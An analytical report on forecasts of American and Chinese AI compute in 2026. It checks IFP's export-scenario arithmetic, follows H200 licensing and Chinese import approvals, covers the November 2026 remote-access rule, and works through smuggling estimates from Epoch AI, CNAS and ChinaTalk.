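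IFP assumes that American chip companies will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It counts one B300 as about 3.8 H100e, so the American total is about 26 million H100e, close to the 25 million that Dean forecast for the whole world. IFP also assumes that the United States gets three-quarters of the American chips that do not go to China and that its partners get the rest.

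The result depends on S, the number of chips sold or smuggled to China, in millions of B300-equivalents. If chipmakers can increase production to serve China, the American advantage in newly acquired compute is:

0.75 × 6.89 ÷ (0.167 + S)

If they are already at capacity, the chips for China come out of everyone else's supply:

0.75 × (6.89 − S) ÷ (0.167 + S)

These two formulas reproduce all of IFP's results:

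| Scenario for 2026 | S | US advantage with extra production | US advantage at fixed production |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, China smuggles 4% of American chips | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all American companies' planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

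IFP's text gives 31 per cent for the case with a 1.6-fold advantage, but only 45 per cent produces that advantage. The 31 per cent is China's share of the total after chipmakers have increased production.

The 26 per cent figure was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45 per cent figure comes from 2024, when Chinese firms were stockpiling chipmaking machines and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. The last row is the least plausible, because Google and Amazon would have to start selling chips to China, when they normally only rent them out.

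The 31-fold advantage is so large mainly because it is a ratio to a very small Chinese supply. If Chinese factories made twice as many chips as IFP assumes, it would fall to about 15-fold. The 4-fold advantage would fall only to 3.5-fold, because imports make up most of China's supply in that scenario. For a forecaster who is unsure about Chinese production, the ratios in the export scenarios are therefore more reliable than the 31-fold figure.

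All of these ratios compare the chips each country gains in one year. If the United States held 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of where new chips have gone, and China held 1.7 million, the total American stock was roughly 8.5 times China's. Another year with no exports or smuggling would raise that ratio to about 15, while a year in which China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output would lower it to about 5.

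President Trump decided in November 2025 not to allow the B30A, so nobody has been able to compare these scenarios with real sales.

### The H200 scenarios and the choice of number format

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) applies the same method to the H200, an older chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. It estimates that the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales.

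The range from 21 to 49 comes entirely from the choice of number format. AI chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and calculations with shorter numbers are faster but less precise. Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. The H200 and Huawei's chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. If American developers learn to use 4-bit arithmetic, their advantage will grow even if they get no more chips.

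IFP assumes that 70 per cent of the compute from American chips made in 2026 can benefit. This includes everything from Nvidia, which has 63 per cent of production, and about half of Google's chips, which add another 7 points. The average gain is:

0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4

Multiplying the 8-bit advantage of 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, which matches IFP's 49 apart from rounding. The B30A study's figure of 31 is also consistent, because that study uses TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. A threefold gain in speed is therefore a 1.5-fold gain in TPP, and 21 × 1.5 is about 31.

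Number format explains less of the range when China can buy H200s:

| Scenario for 2026 | Advantage in 8-bit arithmetic | Advantage if developers also use 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, best case for the US | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, worst case for the US | 1.3 | 2.1 |

IFP's text describes both export ranges as 4-bit, but the lower one must be for 8-bit arithmetic, because 4-bit arithmetic favours the United States. Its summary also gives the lowest figure as 1.2, while the main text gives 1.3.

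Most of the range from 6.7 to 1.2 comes from how many chips China buys and whether they displace chips for other customers, which together change the advantage by a factor of about 3. Switching format changes it by a factor of about 1.7. The format matters less here than in the case without exports because IFP assumes that China also smuggles in some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which can use 4-bit arithmetic.

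As of December 2025, IFP had found no frontier company using the extra 4-bit speed at scale to train models. For inference, where memory is usually the limit, an H200 can get much of the benefit of 4-bit formats by storing a model's values in 4 bits and calculating with them in 8. The lower figures were therefore the better guide at the time, and the higher ones show what American companies could gain if 4-bit training spread.

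This study differs from the B30A study in two other assumptions. An H200 cluster provides about 70 per cent as much 8-bit training compute per dollar as a B300 cluster, so the same Chinese budget buys less compute. IFP allows for up to $15 billion of Chinese subsidies in each scenario, which is not enough to make up the difference. If chipmakers are at capacity, making H200s for China also means making fewer Blackwells for other customers. A wafer of Blackwells provides more compute than a wafer of H200s, so selling to China would then reduce the world's total compute as well as shift some of it to China.

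### The cap of about 890,000 chips

Shortly after IFP's study came out, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports to China. In January 2026 the department began to review applications case by case, and it capped exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that American customers bought a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips in 2025. China could therefore buy about 890,000.

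Importing 890,000 H200s would increase China's stock of compute by about half, since each H200 counts as one H100e and China had about 1.7 million H100e at the start of 2026. IAPS concludes that the imports would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. An increase that large implies a baseline below 356,000 H100e, so IAPS is probably comparing the imports with the compute that China would otherwise add in 2026 rather than with its whole stock.

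The figure of 356,000 is low even as an estimate of the year's additions. IFP expected Chinese companies to make 167,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, which is about 630,000 H100e at its own conversion rate. The full cap would add about 140 per cent to that. The same shipment therefore raises China's compute by 50, 140 or 250 per cent, depending on the baseline. A forecaster who applied the 250 per cent to the stock would add five times as many chips as the shipment contains.

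IAPS also calculates that 280,000 H200s would give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as much compute as the American company xAI had at its Colossus 2 data centre in March 2026. Chinese companies would have to concentrate their purchases to give one developer that many chips. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and splitting the cap equally would have given each 89,000 chips.

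Grunewald's forecast for 2026 gave a 70 per cent chance that China would import the full cap of about 890,000 licensed chips, a 20 per cent chance that it would import some other amount, and a 10 per cent chance that it would import almost none. Using three separate outcomes is more realistic than a smooth curve around a central estimate, because a government decision can open or close the whole channel. But the forecast then depends heavily on the 70 per cent estimate.

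### What reached China in 2026

By May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, almost exactly the estimated cap. But the Chinese government obstructed the imports, and shipments were still trivial in July. A few chips arrived in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* names ByteDance and Tencent as recipients and reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

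By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The report also cites a July article in The Information saying that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

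| H200 chips | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| About 890,000 | The most that the US rule allowed, as IAPS estimates it |
| About 880,000 | Chips that Washington had approved by May |
| About 600,000 | Chips waiting in Hong Kong in early November |
| Fewer than 200,000 | Chips that Beijing might approve, as reported in July |
| About 40,000 | Chips that had entered mainland China by November, according to Grunewald |

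US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a forecaster working from export licences or deliveries could mistakenly add the 600,000 H100e in Hong Kong to China's stock. That would increase the stock by more than a third from the end of 2025, although almost none of those chips were doing any computing. A forecast should still treat them as a possible addition, because they could enter the mainland quickly if Beijing changed its mind.

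Nvidia's accounts support the low number of deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. IFP puts the price of an H200 at $40,000 to $55,000, so this would be 44,000 to 60,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth at least $24 billion at the same prices, so most of them were apparently not part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sold, or the two sources may have overestimated the number.

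Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next quarterly forecast. Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped sales that Washington had approved, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This hints at a reason for the halt but does not explain it.

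It is unclear whether the halt continued after the return of Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales. Huang resigned as chief executive the week before Kress's announcement and was back in the post by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that America should always get the most advanced chips first and that Nvidia must comply with whatever policy the government sets. The written statement does not mention the H200 or licensed sales to China. Whether the halt continued probably matters less for the rest of 2026 than Beijing's policy because, if Reuters' sources are right, Nvidia had already sent far more chips to Hong Kong than China was letting in.

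### How a lower ceiling decides the number of deliveries

A licence permits a sale but does not make it happen. Deliveries cannot exceed the smallest of several limits:

chips delivered ≤ the smallest of (US licences, Chinese approvals, orders, available supply)

In 2026 Chinese approvals were the tightest limit on licensed chip sales. Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than their government let them import, since an H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier.

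IFP misjudged this limit. It expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips to be short-lived or to shrink, because Huawei could not meet demand and Beijing would not want to fall further behind. In its H200 study, it noted that China had not restricted that chip and predicted strong demand. The demand did appear, but Beijing was willing to leave companies short of compute to reduce their dependence on American technology. Forecasters had some warning, because Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip in 2025.

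Grunewald's forecast does better because it put a 10 per cent chance on almost no imports. About 40,000 chips is less than 5 per cent of the cap, which is close to that outcome. One unlikely result does not show that the probabilities were wrong, but 70 per cent was high for an outcome that required Washington to license nearly all the chips, Beijing to admit them and Nvidia to deliver them. If those three conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 89 per cent.

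Uncertainty about several limits also lowers the average. Suppose that the American limit and the Chinese limit are each equally likely to be 200,000 or 800,000 chips, independently of each other. Each averages 500,000. But deliveries reach 800,000 only if both limits are high, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average delivery is:

0.75 × 200,000 + 0.25 × 800,000 = 350,000

A forecaster who estimated both limits at 500,000 and took the smaller would expect 150,000 chips too many.

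Because so few licensed H200s were delivered, China's stock at the end of 2026 is probably below the range of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, unless smuggling or Chinese production were much higher than Grunewald expected.

Sales that need no licence can still be limited in other ways. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is weak enough to comply with the export rules. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

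That would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Each presumably has a TPP below the export threshold of 4,800, so it counts as less than about 0.3 H100e. The deliveries would add at most about 45,000 to 90,000 H100e, which could still be more than all the H200s that had entered the mainland by November. Filling every order would add up to 900,000 H100e, about as much as the full H200 cap. In this case the main limit is how many cards Nvidia supplies.

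### Renting compute abroad

A Chinese company can also rent a cluster in another country to use Nvidia chips that it could not legally import. It sends its data and programs over the internet and gets back a trained model or a model's output. Until November 2026, US controls applied mostly to shipping chips, so these rentals were largely unrestricted.

The best-known case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which rents clusters from the American cloud company Oracle. Oracle owns the chips, so counting chips by owner places them under the United States, although ByteDance decides what runs on them. It is unclear how much of China's total compute comes from such contracts.

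Rentals are harder to count than imports. No chip crosses the Chinese border, so there is no customs record in China, and cloud companies do not normally publish how many chips each customer uses. A Chinese group can also sign through a subsidiary in a third country. Customers may reserve machines for years or rent them for a few hours, so a count on one day can differ from the average over a year.

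Estimates therefore have to start from assumptions about shares. King estimates that rentals add more than 60 per cent to China's compute, and ChinaTalk's estimate works out at about 56 per cent. Neither comes from a count of contracts, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Counting rented chips by user instead of owner adds them to China's total and subtracts them from everyone else's. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 1.7 million of the world's 20 million H100e, including smuggled chips, and everyone else owned about 11 times as much. If Chinese companies also rented 1 million H100e, they used 2.7 million and everyone else used 17.3 million, or 6.4 times as much.

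The effect on IFP's scenarios would be even larger, because they count machines rented to Chinese companies as American or partner compute. If Chinese companies rented 5 per cent of the chips that the United States acquires in the scenario without exports or smuggling, the American advantage would fall from 31-fold to less than 12-fold.

Forecasting the effects of a restriction requires counting China's compute both by user and by owner. Counting by user is better for forecasting which models Chinese developers can train, because a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. Counting by owner shows how much compute China would keep if foreign governments cut off access.

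### What the rules of November 2026 restrict

In November 2026 the US government extended its controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November, filed it for public inspection the next day and put it into force on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

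The rule requires a licence but does not ban rentals outright. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the rule also applies based on the location of a customer's ultimate parent, ByteDance cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

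Compute is significant above a total TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is only about 200 B300 chips, while the clusters that train leading models contain tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several small sites on one network. To supply 1 million H100e without a licence, cloud companies would need more than 1,300 separate sites, each just under the limit.

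The control also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Most cloud companies need a steady supply of new American chips, so the threat is serious even if nobody can take back the chips they already have.

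A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies that meet reporting requirements. Oracle could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part, but it would need one under the remote-access part to give ByteDance access to more than about 760 H100s there.

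Some rentals may continue. The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which videos or products to show a user, which could matter greatly to ByteDance. The rule also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. BIS may also grant licences. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and both the 760-chip limit and the definition of linked data centres could change.

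Restricting rentals has no direct effect on China's stock in a forecast that counts compute by owner, because Chinese companies do not own the rented machines. In ChinaTalk's count by user, ending all rentals would cut China's compute by 36 per cent. That cut could happen within months, whereas a ban on chip sales only slows the growth of the stock. Cloud companies could rent the same machines to other customers, so the compute would go to the rest of the world.

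## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the largest uncertainty in estimates of how much compute Chinese companies own. Licensed sales show up in company accounts, but smugglers hide where their chips go, and few officials look for them. The US has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS.

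Researchers estimate the total number of smuggled chips by starting from known cases and estimating how many were missed. They can use cases from outside China, where prosecutors and journalists trace chips that buyers diverted from their declared destination, or from inside China, where reporters find people selling banned chips. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two approaches should give about the same total.

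Epoch AI used both in April 2026 to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through the end of 2025, about 39% of the 1.7 million that Chinese companies owned. The estimate covers finished chips that physically entered China and excludes machines rented abroad. It also excludes smuggled memory, which affects how many chips China can make itself.

### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI collected 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and investigative reporting, and left out attempts that were known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for almost 90 per cent of the compute:

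| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | What the model assumes reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | 80,000 | 141,000 | Between half and all |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 | Between none and all |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Varies by case |

The two large cases rest on different kinds of evidence. US prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. They specify only $510 million of servers that arrived there, but allege that the front company could not have used or stored what it bought. The Megaspeed figure is the number of processors unaccounted for in an inventory. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's staff counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and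 nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are.

Epoch AI also applies a general discount for false or exaggerated allegations, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that has come to light:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

With the midpoint of each range in the table and the smaller cases at full value, the known cases come to:

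(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The total then depends mostly on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is close to the result of Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side, which has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

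The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, with a median of 25, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5. The discrepancy matters only for the low end of the smuggling estimate, which it changes by about 65,000 H100e in the simple calculation. An error at the bottom of the detection range would matter much more. Lowering the rate from 25 to 10 per cent adds about 900,000 H100e, while raising it from 25 to 80 per cent removes about 420,000, which is why the distribution of estimates has a long upper tail.

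Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on studies of tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover years of earlier deals. That seems right for large operations that keep invoices, but less convincing for the many small sellers. Investigators may also know of cases they have not yet made public.

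The detection rate is especially hard to estimate when two cases account for most of the known volume. Suppose prosecutors announced another case tomorrow, in which 100,000 H100e had reached China before 2026. The model's estimate of undetected smuggling probably already included those chips, so a forecaster should account for much of the new case by raising the detection rate. Keeping the rate at 25 per cent would instead add 400,000 H100e to the total.

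### Counting sellers inside China

The resale-side estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took much of this method from Grunewald and Fist, who built it to estimate smuggling in 2024.

In July 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found about 70 distributors advertising banned Nvidia chips and contacted 25 of them directly. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. Some sellers may have been fake or have run several shops, and others may not have advertised, so Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double, giving a 90 per cent interval of 38 to 150 sellers. They also assumed that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

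Both ranges span a large ratio, so their natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist also gave a 20 per cent chance that a few large companies were buying in bulk and passing chips on to China, which raised the median. They gave another 5 per cent to the possibility that their whole framework was wrong. Their final median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

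The weakest input is the number of chips per seller. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, at which rate 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000. They assumed a much higher typical volume because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. This is reasonable, since a few big sellers can dominate a market, but most of the estimated 140,000 chips therefore come from a judgement about sales that nobody observed.

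As a check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

This is the number on offer in December 2024, not the number sold over the year. Some listings were probably fake, and most sellers did not mention their stock. Grunewald and Fist therefore treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

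Epoch AI kept the range for the number of sellers in 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists were counting sellers. It also raised the upper limit on sales per seller to 40,000 chips a year for April to July 2025, when the US had blocked Nvidia's H20 and one seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that intermediaries handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and divides the result by 0.82.

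Epoch AI also changed how the simulation draws sales volumes. If all 75 sellers get the same random volume, the total can be anything from 15,000 to 900,000 chips. If each seller gets a separate draw, high and low draws mostly cancel out, and the total nearly always falls between about 150,000 and 260,000. Epoch AI used a method between these two, combining one random shock to the whole market with further variation for each seller. The resulting median for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

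### Why the combined median is 660,000

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion side because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000, because the simulation draws one number from each side and averages them.

Suppose that each side were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million H100e. The median of each is 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs, with these averages in thousands:

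300, 400, 400, 500, **650**, 650, 750, 750, 1,000

The median of the averages is 650,000 because one high draw raises an average well above 500,000, while a low draw cannot lower it as much. The averages are also less spread out because an extreme result now requires two extreme draws, so the chance of 1 million falls from one in three to one in nine.

The same thing happens with Epoch AI's figures. Both sides resemble lognormal distributions, which are skewed distributions whose logarithms follow a bell curve. If the draws are independent and the diversion side has 60 per cent of the weight, the average has a median of about 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, nearly the same as the published 290,000 to 1.6 million.

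The narrower interval is hard to justify. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty when their errors are unrelated, but these two share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear on the resale side, and some of the chips that reporters saw for sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. A forecaster who did not know which method to trust could instead pick one at random in each run of the simulation, keeping the 60–40 weighting. The median would then be about 590,000 H100e, a change of only a tenth, and the interval would be about 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider interval probably represents the uncertainty better.

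### Chip counts and the mix of models

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 452,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a range from 193,500 to 1.345 million. It took the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation. Epoch AI's median is almost 50 per cent higher, partly because it counts more chips and partly because it assumes more powerful ones:

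| Estimate | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 0.76 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 0.94 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 1.44 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 1.71 | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 1.24 times as many smuggled chips as CNAS and 1.24 times as much compute per chip, so the two differences contribute equally to the gap between their compute estimates. CNAS assumed that about 67 per cent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest were mostly A100s, which count as about 0.32 H100e each. Epoch AI put the share of H100s and H200s at about 83 per cent.

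For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.30 times as many smuggled chips as ChinaTalk does, and 1.19 times as much compute per chip. It assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which count as roughly 2.5 H100e each. Good evidence supports a large Blackwell share. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most popular banned chip on the Chinese market in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of Blackwell chips from that April.

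ChinaTalk's total also contains a conversion error. It counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, but the mix of chips that CNAS assumed would equal only a little over 100,000 H100e. Correcting this would lower the total to about 415,000 H100e.

The mix of chips matters even more for growth. In Epoch AI's estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while smuggled compute tripled. Even if smugglers moved the same number of chips every year, they would bring in more compute as Nvidia's chips improved. Forecasters should therefore project the number of chips and the computing power of each chip separately.

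All three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but this is weak confirmation because they share so many inputs. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. If the typical seller moved half as many chips as Grunewald and Fist assumed, their estimate, ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale estimate would all be about twice as high as they should be, and only Epoch AI's diversion estimate would be unaffected.

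ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both rely on the Supermicro case. Before news of the indictment, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30 per cent to 312,000.

Later articles can make the evidence look broader than it is by repeating existing estimates. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, or ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e misreported as a number of chips.

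None of these figures measures how useful the chips are. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order of that size is enough to serve users or run small experiments, but a developer would need hundreds of such orders to build a leading training cluster.

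### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on sellers or indictments. When one country ships goods to another, the exports recorded by the first should roughly match the imports recorded by the second. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared these records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, five months after its main estimate.

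The gap is $3.2 billion. Servers in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases cost about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, and older H100s cost about $25,000 each. If smuggled AI servers at these prices made up the whole gap, they would total roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which could explain a gap of a few per cent, but not a Chinese figure six times the Malaysian one. Goods that pass through a third port can appear under different countries in the two sets of records, which could explain more of the gap. The category also includes servers without AI chips, so the $3.2 billion is not a direct measure of smuggling.

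Two seizures suggest that some servers might be missing from Malaysia's export figures because exporters declare them as other goods. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline price is in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second shipment, declared as electric components. But the second shipment was worth only 0.4 per cent of the trade gap, and both seizures took place after the period that Juniewicz studied.

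Public records of individual shipments are incomplete too. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It counted only chips that the documents and trade data explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The trade gap makes a very low estimate of smuggling less plausible, but it does little to narrow Epoch AI's range. Even the low end of 290,000 H100e could include 130,000 to 210,000 smuggled through Malaysia. Adding the gap to the known cases could also count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia.

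### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Grunewald writes that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. When journalists reported specific cases, Nvidia replied that it required customers and partners to follow the export rules. It also said that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit".

Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled the public with his earlier statements. Huang replied that they were not a lie, citing his belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his opening statement, he had also said he believed Nvidia had not sold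 restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China.

The denials were never strong evidence that smuggling was small. Grunewald and Fist point out that American exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully, which gives them a reason not to find out where their chips end up. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, which may sell them to distributors and resellers before they reach users. Huang's testimony is also little help in estimating how many chips were smuggled, because he gave no number.

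Nvidia's findings about Megaspeed could change the estimate more. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes. But Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

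In the simple calculation with a 25 per cent detection rate, clearing Megaspeed completely would lower the diversion estimate from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. If all 50,000 of its missing chips turned up in China, the estimate would rise to about 790,000 H100e. These estimates differ by about 360,000 H100e, even though the missing chips amount to only 111,000 H100e, because the model multiplies the number of known chips to allow for undetected ones.

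Huang also said that Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. If it works, investigators will detect a larger share of future smuggling, and a forecaster who kept dividing the detected amount by 25 per cent would overestimate the total.

### Smuggling as a fixed percentage of other supply

Some forecasters estimate smuggling without modelling sellers and detection rates. Grunewald's forecast for 2026, for example, sets smuggling at about 10 per cent of the compute China gets from other sources. The figure is the CNAS median for 2024.

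Of the 320,000 B300-equivalents in the forecast, licensed H200s would supply about 60 per cent and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25. The H200s that had actually entered mainland China by November come to at most 16,000 B300-equivalents. Leaving out chips that Huawei got through proxy fabrication, the shortcut gives:

| B300-equivalents in 2026 | Licensed sales as forecast | Licensed sales almost stopped |
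|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 16,000 |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Smuggling at 10% of the above | 27,000 | 10,000 |

In Grunewald's estimates, smuggling falls by almost two-thirds when legal sales stop. Grunewald concedes that it should rise instead, and events in 2025 suggest the same. After the US blocked the H20 in April, more than $1 billion of banned chips were sold in China by July, according to the Financial Times, and grey-market demand seemed to weaken once Washington lifted the restriction.

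A forecaster can fix the direction by starting from a level of smuggling and adding a fraction of the lost imports:

smuggling = starting level + offset share × cut in licensed imports

The offset share here covers only the part of the cut that smugglers replace. If they replace 10 per cent of the 176,000 B300-equivalents that did not arrive, smuggling rises from 27,000 to about 45,000, more than four times the 10,000 that the shortcut gives. Nobody has measured this share, and it could be much higher or lower than 10 per cent.

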